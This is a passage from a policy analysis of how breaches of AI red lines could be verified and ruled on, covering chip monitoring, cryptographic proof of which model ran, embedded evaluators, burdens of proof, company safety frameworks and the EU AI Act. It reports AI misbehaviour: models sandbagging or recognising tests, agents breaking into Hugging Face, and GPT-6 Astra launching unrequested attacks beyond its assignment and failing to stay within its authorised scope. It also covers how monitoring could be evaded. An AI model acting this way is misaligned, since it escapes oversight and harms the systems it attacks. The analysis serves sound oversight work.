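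Broad lines avoid these problems but are hard to apply, which is a worse problem, at least for a body that has to give reasons for its rulings. One Athens line would bar the release of any system able to shift beliefs at a scale that "threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users". That wording will not go out of date, but it's hard to see how a panel could tell a company in advance whether its product complied, or defend a ruling that the company disputed. Governments could also apply such a line to their rivals' systems and excuse their own.

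Insisting on precision also carries a risk. Several Athens participants argued that the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" of manipulation could prevent anyone from ever acting on harms that are slow and vary from person to person. They also noted that AI-driven improvement of AI is gradual and already under way, so any threshold for it will look arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same sense, but people can still comply with them and be caught breaking them.

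The most promising solution is to write the line at two levels. The prohibition stays broad and stable, while a technical body writes and publishes the test and revises it as models and tools improve. An Athens proposal has this structure. Governments would set the outcomes and acceptable levels of risk, and licensed independent certifiers would work out the technical criteria and check models against them. For self-replication, the prohibition could be a ban on systems that can spread beyond their operators' control, and the technical body could use a test like the one above, with a new target and new scaffolding every few months.

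Whoever revises the test has a great deal of power. A small change to the scaffolding or the number of attempts allowed could make a company's most valuable product fail, so the company would have a strong incentive to lobby over it. Governments would need to agree on who may make such changes, and on whether a model that passed last year's test can keep running after it fails this year's.

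## What evidence a ruling would need

Even with an agreed test and an agreed body to revise it, a panel could not rule on a system without evidence of what the system can do or has done. Developers currently hold most of that evidence.

| Evidence | Lines it bears on | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Capability lines; behaviour lines only if the model acts the same way outside the test | Developers, and outside testers for the versions they receive |
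| Training records, such as saved versions of the model and its training data | Capability lines, and signs that training rewarded deception | Developers |
| Logs of a model's work inside the company | Behaviour lines, such as power-seeking | Developers |
| Records of what customers do with a model | Use lines, and the weapons line | Developers and cloud companies; for downloadable models, often only the users |
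| Incident reports | Behaviour and use lines | Developers and the organisations that suffered the harm |
| Chip locations, power draw and network traffic | Limits on training, as a stand-in for capability lines | Data-centre operators, chip makers and exporters |
| Military orders and procurement files | Use lines that bind states, such as a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons | Governments |

The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, have weak access to the evidence developers hold. No US federal law makes companies report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, though some states have passed such laws. China's government has wide powers over its companies, but many of the country's best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a model or its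 logs. In September 2026 the two countries agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangement includes no verification, so a government that received a warning would have to rely on the other's account.

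### Checking chips

Twelve researchers, several of them Chinese, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on 24 November 2026 (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They want governments to turn their goals into "concrete, checkable claims" before choosing a verification method. An example of such a claim is "the model we serve is the one you tested", as opposed to "our AI is under control". They describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say the mechanisms vary in maturity.

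*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes in much more technical detail how such checks could work. It assumes a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evading the rules, and it does not cover enforcement.

Scher and Thiergart start with the specialised chips that train and run AI. Countries would declare their data centres and register the chips in them. Inspectors would count a random sample, and cameras would show whether any chips left the building. This needs no new technology. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the time they are made. Alternatively, a chip could exchange signals with servers around the world, which would estimate its location from the delay. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, and Scher and Thiergart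 expected a sufficiently secure version to take at least two years to develop.

A verifier who knows where the chips are still needs to know what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the data-centre operator log every job and that the verifier re-run some of them on computers both sides trust, to see whether the results match. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all the hours the chips could have worked, too few hours remain for a secret training run. This accounting is inexact because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A job logged as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25, and a cheat could try to hide work in the difference.

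Inspectors could also limit large training runs without looking at the jobs, by letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text answers to users but not to take part efficiently in a training run spread over many groups. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster.

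Evidence about undeclared data centres is harder to get. Scher and Thiergart think searches might find sites with more than 50,000 chips but wouldn't rely on searching. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a lower threshold, equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but acknowledges that this comes from a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study. Several sites of 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run while each is too small to find.

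Some checks could start sooner because export controls already give officials a reason to track chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. These methods could all be ready in about a year, and the US export-control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out.

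These methods could all expose a breach of a limit on training, but they couldn't show directly that a system had crossed one of the five Beijing lines, because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a system does or can do. Chip monitoring would probably have missed Palisade's chain of copies, since each copy needed only one machine.

### Proving which model ran

A panel that relies on an evaluation needs to know that the developer gave the testers the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and code and signs it. An inspector compares this with the fingerprint of the model customers use, without seeing the weights. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem mostly solved in principle, but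 they doubt existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Cryptographic proofs rely less on the chip. In November 2026 Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a specific model produced a specific reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the company first commits to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Each reply then comes with a proof, which is about 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use. A regulator might therefore use them for spot checks, but not for every reply. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the published paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code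 match exactly.

Proofs like these could catch a company that gives testers a weaker model or changes its product after the test, but they cannot show whether the model is dangerous. If a model deliberately fails a test, even a perfect cryptographic proof would establish only that the model that failed was the one meant to be tested.

Records of actions would be more useful for behaviour lines. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that AI systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and that these records need not be held only by the developer. A panel could use them to establish that an agent had opened an account or copied a file. The panel would still have to judge whether the agent had thereby increased its power "unduly".

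Specialists differ on how soon states could rely on any of this. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, thinks researchers need to make significant progress on the open problems before states could be confident. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they describe need years of development, but physical access can often make up for missing technology. These views are compatible, because states that let inspectors in could start early with fairly crude methods, while states that want to keep their secrets will have to wait for better ones.

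### Putting evaluators inside the company

People can examine claims that are too imprecise to prove cryptographically. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for this reason. An employee can describe how a company reacted to a worrying result, which chips do not record. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection among the main mechanisms, and warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight.

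Since September 2026, attention has moved to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access to a finished model is not enough. External testers usually received a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks arise months earlier, when the company is still training the model or using it internally. OpenAI's agents were at this stage when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so a test of the final version could not have caught the break-in.

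On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make such evaluations credible. More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its five conditions are, in substance:

- Evaluators are independent of the developers. No frontier developer owns or governs them or gives them other significant business, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
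- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
- The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering findings, by litigation or otherwise, and the evaluators' funding is secure even if they make such findings.
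- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Sensitive data belonging to customers is an exception.

The conditions on publication and access would matter most to a panel, because it can hardly base a ruling on a conclusion if it isn't allowed to see the evidence. The exception for customers' data is understandable, but that data would often contain the evidence that a customer crossed a red line on use. Embedded evaluators are therefore better placed to find breaches by models than breaches by users.

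The first arrangements fall short of the letter. In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant, who welcomes the step but thinks six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other AI research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the teams and choose which staff they interview. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

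Apollo's terms show how such limits could affect a ruling. According to thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which helps, but a panel reading the report would still not know the fact itself.

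Negotiations over who controls publication have been tense. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. OpenAI denied wanting approval over full reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

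### A flagged system may still be innocent

Even excellent evidence leaves a panel with a decision to make, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 2% of AI systems breach a certain red line. A test catches 90% of the systems in breach, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 1,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 18 | 2 | 20 |
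| Not in breach | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The test flags 67 systems, of which 18 are in breach, so the chance that a flagged system is in breach is 18/67, or about 27%. That is much lower than most people would guess for a test that catches 90% of breaches. It is so low because compliant systems are far more common, so the 5% of them that the test wrongly flags outnumber the breaches it catches.

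Should the panel halt a flagged system? That depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Call the probability of a breach *p*, the cost of wrongly halting a compliant system *H*, and the cost of missing a real breach *M*. If the panel orders a halt, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *H*. If it lets the system run, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Halting is the cheaper choice when

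(1 − *p*) × *H* < *p* × *M*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*).

If a wrongful halt does 1 unit of harm and a missed breach does 9, the panel should order a halt when the probability of a breach is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At 27% it should order the halt, since the expected harm is about 0.7 units from halting and 2.4 from waiting. A panel using the "more likely than not" standard, which is usual in civil courts, should not order the halt on the same evidence, because 27% is below 50%.

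The cost rule sets the bar at 50% only when a missed breach and a wrongful halt are equally bad. People who fear catastrophe from AI think a missed breach would be vastly worse, which would justify a low bar. But a company facing a halt would consider a wrongful one much more harmful than they do, and would also count the benefits its customers lose. In this example, halting is right as long as a missed breach is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful halt. The rule also assumes that a halt prevents the harm. If thousands of people have already downloaded the model, a halt may achieve little, and the case for ordering one is weaker.

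The halt should not count as a ruling that the developer broke the rules. Nearly three in four of the systems halted at this stage would be compliant, and a panel that publicly declared a breach each time would soon lose its authority. A sensible procedure would probably require a low standard of evidence for a temporary halt and a higher one for a ruling, as courts can grant an interim injunction before deciding a case.

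During the halt, the panel could order a second test. If that test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, a system that fails both has an 87% chance of being in breach, which is enough for either standard. But independence is hard to achieve, because two laboratories that use the same scaffolding and the same deliberately vulnerable machine are likely to make the same mistakes.

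The result also depends heavily on the invented 2%, and nobody knows the real figure for any of the declared lines. If only 0.5% of systems were in breach, a flagged system would have an 8% chance of being in breach, below even the 10% bar. If 10% were, the chance would be 67%. Panel members who start with different views about how dangerous AI systems are could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same test result while reasoning correctly.

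### When models recognise the test

The calculation assumes, optimistically, that testers know how often their test fails. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from results about settings other than the specific ones tested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs Scher and Thiergart, adds in its *Summary* (2026) of their work that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

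A model that recognises a test makes this worse, because it can behave well during the test or hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If half of the systems that the test would have caught now recognise it and pass, the catch rate falls from 90% to 45%. The chance that a flagged system is in breach falls from 27% to 16%, which is still above the 10% bar. The chance that a system which passes is in breach rises more than fivefold, from 0.2% to 1.2%. Sandbagging therefore mainly makes clean results less reliable, and those are the results a developer would cite in its defence. The effect is probably greatest for the most capable systems, since they are likely to be the best at spotting a test.

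Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Scher and Thiergart think that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that a test has revealed everything the model can do.

Logs of ordinary work can help with this problem because a model has less reason to suspect a test when it is doing its normal job. Training records can also help by showing whether the developer accidentally rewarded deceptive behaviour. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, which uses both, will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. But logs can be enormous. According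 to Mother Jones, investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' output often wrong or overconfident.

### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The Beijing statement put that burden on developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has a related structure, in which developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This structure leaves open what should happen to a claim they can neither verify nor falsify.

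With the invented numbers, the ruling depends heavily on who must prove what. If an accuser must show that a breach is more likely than not, no system would lose on one test alone, because even a flagged system has only a 27% chance of being in breach. If the developer must instead show that the chance is below 1%, an untested system fails to meet the requirement at 2%, and a system that passes the original test meets it at 0.2%. A system that passes the weakened test, which some models recognise, still has a 1.2% chance of being in breach, so it does not meet the requirement. No developer could meet it with that test alone, however safe its model was, so the burden of proof would amount to a ban.

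Some campaigners would welcome that, but a government that wants a red line and not a general moratorium needs something less severe. There is still a strong case for placing much of the burden of proof on developers, because they hold the training records and internal logs. If the accuser had to prove everything, a company could protect itself by keeping poor records or refusing to share them.

A fair compromise would require the accuser to produce some initial evidence, such as a failed test, a suspicious log or a credible whistleblower's account. The developer would then have to answer it with its own records. If it withheld them without a good reason, the panel could assume that they were unfavourable, as courts sometimes do with missing documents. If such a panel existed, it could draw this inference when Apollo used its right to report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

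The same approach is harder to apply to states, which often have real military reasons for refusing access. Scher and Thiergart already expect the monitored country to argue that its chips had no spare hours for a forbidden training run, and treaty inspectorates have long relied on similar declarations. Scher and Thiergart also recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. Inspections would then be less intrusive, and a government that still refused them would have fewer innocent explanations.

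## How AI developers rule on their own thresholds

Frontier developers already make limited rulings on their own capability thresholds, while campaigners and diplomats discuss who should rule on a breach. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared for the first time that a model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest level in the company's safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

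The companies publicly accepted this role at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

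According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and the steps it would take to stay below them. If mitigations could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Details of the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments are not law. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists them as a private-sector proposal that has not been enacted.

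The threshold in the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose a model can break into hospital computers on its own, but its developer reliably stops anyone from using it that way. The developer has kept its Seoul commitment because the remaining risk is low, even though the model's ability alone crosses the Beijing red line on cyberattacks.

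Each company also chooses its own thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still proposed shared standards as a starting point.

### How a safety framework works

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* explains that some companies began writing frameworks before Seoul because regulation had not caught up with the technology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document first published in December 2023. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths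 or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

OpenAI's staff do the testing, and outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The staff run automated evaluations on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best scaffolding available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability. These rules settle in advance several questions that a panel on self-replication would have to argue about.

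OpenAI sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, which judges whether the model has reached a threshold and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and he can decide without the group. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

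OpenAI promises to publish its findings for major releases, although it may redact or summarise them. Employees can request a summary. The framework doesn't require the company to notify any government of a ruling.

Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development. For Critical models in all three areas, OpenAI added an instruction to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The Global Call's organisers cite the cybersecurity version of this promise as evidence that companies have begun to put red lines into practice.

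As with other decisions, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides whether to make them. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", and that experts disagreed about the new policy.

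OpenAI's definitions are often more precise than those in the Beijing statement. One test for Critical self-improvement is whether a model lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI could measure that, but only after months of the acceleration it was worried about. Another indicator, a "superhuman" research agent, could be detected sooner but is vaguer. Self-replication, the first of the Beijing lines, has no threshold yet. OpenAI classes it as a subject for research and plans to set a threshold later.

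Critics have focused on the decision itself. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi objected that the 2023 version gave no group inside the company a veto. He compared this with the Challenger disaster, in which engineers could advise against the launch but not stop it. OpenAI stated in 2025 that its advisory group cannot block a decision by refusing to take part. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called it "much better" on the risks of using misaligned models internally, but objected that the framework is a weak commitment because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

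Anthropic and Google DeepMind assign the steps similarly. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Changes to the policy needed approval from the board, which first had to consult a trust that elects some of the directors. This was a somewhat stronger check than OpenAI's, where the board can reverse a change but its approval is not required.

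The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Staff run tests designed to give a warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, which a governance body within the company must find adequate before an external release. Google DeepMind aims, but is not obliged, to inform governments about a model that poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

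### GPT-6 Astra and the promise to halt

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, it described which work had stopped in an update, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It later made the formal designation in *Path to Astra* (2026).

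| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | Development and release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical level not ruled out | OpenAI pauses Astra work that does not meet new security controls; other Astra work goes on |
| 18 August | No new finding | Some Astra training and tests are running; many workloads remain paused; the largest planned training run is on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding | OpenAI restarts the large run |
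| 1 September | Critical | OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient for release; some small experimental runs remain on hold |
| 3 September | No new finding | Release begins; only selected testers get the most advanced cyber capabilities |

OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so not all of the delay was a response to the threshold.

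The framework in force was apparently still the April 2025 text, because the *Path to Astra* announcement links to that version. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends first on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI broke the promise, because it stopped only the Astra work it classed as unacceptable and carried on with the rest. If it began only with the designation on 1 September, OpenAI could say that its safeguards were ready by then, so it had no reason to halt.

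The later date fits the wording better. The instruction to halt applies to models that meet the Critical definition, while the framework requires extra safeguards for models that the company only expects to meet it. But this reading lets the company postpone the duty to halt by taking longer to decide. Astra may well have had the ability throughout August. OpenAI attributed the change in its finding to more evidence and further tests, although some training continued during those weeks and could have made the model more capable.

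The other difficulty is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. In the 2025 framework, it gave detailed examples only for the High level and wrote that it expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI made the designation without having published a revised text.

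In its August and September announcements, OpenAI described many safeguards, including stronger isolation of test environments, limits on network access, and monitors that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI may have set an internal Critical standard and met it, but outsiders have no published standard to compare the safeguards with. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this layer. Other layers might catch those requests, but OpenAI did not publish a figure for how much risk may remain at the Critical level.

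OpenAI seems to have changed its promise while carrying it out, replacing a halt with a partial pause in which work resumed as each workload met the new controls. By its own account, the company kept its more general promise to strengthen safeguards during development, and it accepted real delays to do so. Someone who had read only the halt clause quoted by the Global Call would have expected a full halt.

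### What outsiders could confirm

Most of the evidence for the designation came from OpenAI. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

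Maintainers of the affected software can check the newly discovered flaws once OpenAI discloses them. Confirming the flaws would show that the model has unusual skills, but it would not settle whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" critical systems, or whether the flaws cover all levels of severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed the company's conclusions without independently testing them.

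A company's finding against its own product is easier to believe than one in its favour, because an unfavourable finding brings delays and extra costs. It still isn't perfectly reliable, since calling a product "too powerful to release in full" also advertises it. The claim that the safeguards were sufficient was more doubtful, because it favoured the company.

An outside result on one part of that claim points in a different direction. OpenAI built tests that baited models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In its simulation, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The Next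 Web reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

Both results can be right, because the tests were different and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Neither test measured the released product with all its safeguards on. But anyone relying on OpenAI's announcement would have concluded that Astra was much less likely than its predecessor to exceed its instructions, and the institute's findings came out on 28 September, almost four weeks after the designation.

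### Holding back, and when a rival is close

On the same day, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed on 18 November that the company was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

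This is the best evidence that self-judgement can work. OpenAI found a fault that outsiders would have struggled to find before release, and gave up a planned product because of it. The fault was in the model's behaviour, so a panel that looked only at capability thresholds could have missed it. But we can't tell from one visible case of restraint how often companies find similar faults and release anyway. OpenAI had also introduced new requirements since the summer, including safety cases, and these may have influenced the decision more than the April 2025 framework did.

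Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, centres on roadmaps for future safety work and regular risk reports. Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026). The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

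There is a serious argument for requiring a developer to pause only if it has a significant lead. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may end up no safer. But when two companies are level and both reach a dangerous threshold, neither has to pause, even if each would gladly stop if the other did. The rule would be weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

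Anthropic also has to judge whether it has a significant lead, which means estimating what its rivals have built but not released. OpenAI's clause on rivals poses a similar problem, although it requires rigorous confirmation. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore made some of their restraint depend on what their competitors do.

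Anthropic can still choose to pause after dropping the pledge, but nobody can hold it to a promise to do so. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch, relays Anthropic's statement that it delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, independently of any security incident.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but ruled that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The two findings are consistent if the help falls short of what a novel weapon requires. The Beijing line on weapons is worded more broadly and covers any substantial help with design, so a panel applying it could reasonably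 have ruled the other way on the same evidence.

### Should developers judge themselves?

The developers' case rests on access, speed and expertise. They hold most of the evidence and can test a model while building it. OpenAI issued a public warning within days of its first worrying results on Astra, which an outside panel would find hard to match. Some decisions have to be faster still. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August, if its system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Most of the people who understand the model and its test environment also work at the company.

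These are good reasons to let developers find the facts and stop dangerous work, but much weaker reasons to let them decide when to resume. Stopping is urgent, but a company that has already stopped can usually wait for somebody else to examine its safeguards. Waiting would delay its work and might lose it customers, so it is badly placed to make the decision alone. At OpenAI, the person with the final say on whether a model is safe enough is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

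Developers' power to change their own rules makes the conflict of interest worse. Companies need to revise their thresholds as tests go out of date, and OpenAI had openly planned to do so. But when a company rewrites a threshold while deciding whether a product has crossed it, outsiders can hardly tell whether the change is a correction or an excuse. A fixed notice period, or a rule that changes apply only to later models, would help while still allowing revisions.

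OpenAI has itself argued for shared rules. On 21 September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. In the proposal of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, suggested requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI cited its own pause in training as a costly decision made without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

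The proposal does not specify how its levels would be enforced, and it would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so nobody else can verify them. A common threshold on this scale would still depend on what each company reports about its own models.

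The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds some outside scrutiny. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

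The auditor is the more important addition for OpenAI, because its board already had a safety committee. Auditors of internal controls usually check whether a company followed its own procedures. In the Astra case, an auditor could have confirmed that the advisory group saw the test results, that the chief executive made the decision and that the paused workloads stopped. The auditor could also have checked whether OpenAI had written down a Critical standard before it restarted the large run on 28 August. But if the auditor had found no written standard, the accord would not have given anyone the power to stop the run.

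## What national and European regulators can rule on

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to withdraw an AI model from the EU market, and to fine it if it refuses. The White House accord gives nobody this power. The Commission's power comes from the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024. The Act also bans some AI practices outright, so regulators in Europe can already rule on breaches of at least a few of the declared red lines.

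### The EU's banned practices

The first bans applied from 2 February 2025. They overlap with several of the red lines on AI use that the Global Call's organisers give as examples, but the bans are usually narrower.

| Example from the Global Call's organisers | Nearest rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Mass surveillance | Bans on scraping facial images to build databases, on inferring political opinions from biometric data and, with exceptions, on live facial recognition by police in public places |
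| Mass manipulation | Ban on subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm or are likely to |
| Manipulation of minors | Ban on exploiting people's age, under the same condition |
| AI-generated child abuse material | Ban since 2 December 2026 |
| AI that passes itself off as human | No ban, but a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons | None, because the Act excludes military systems |

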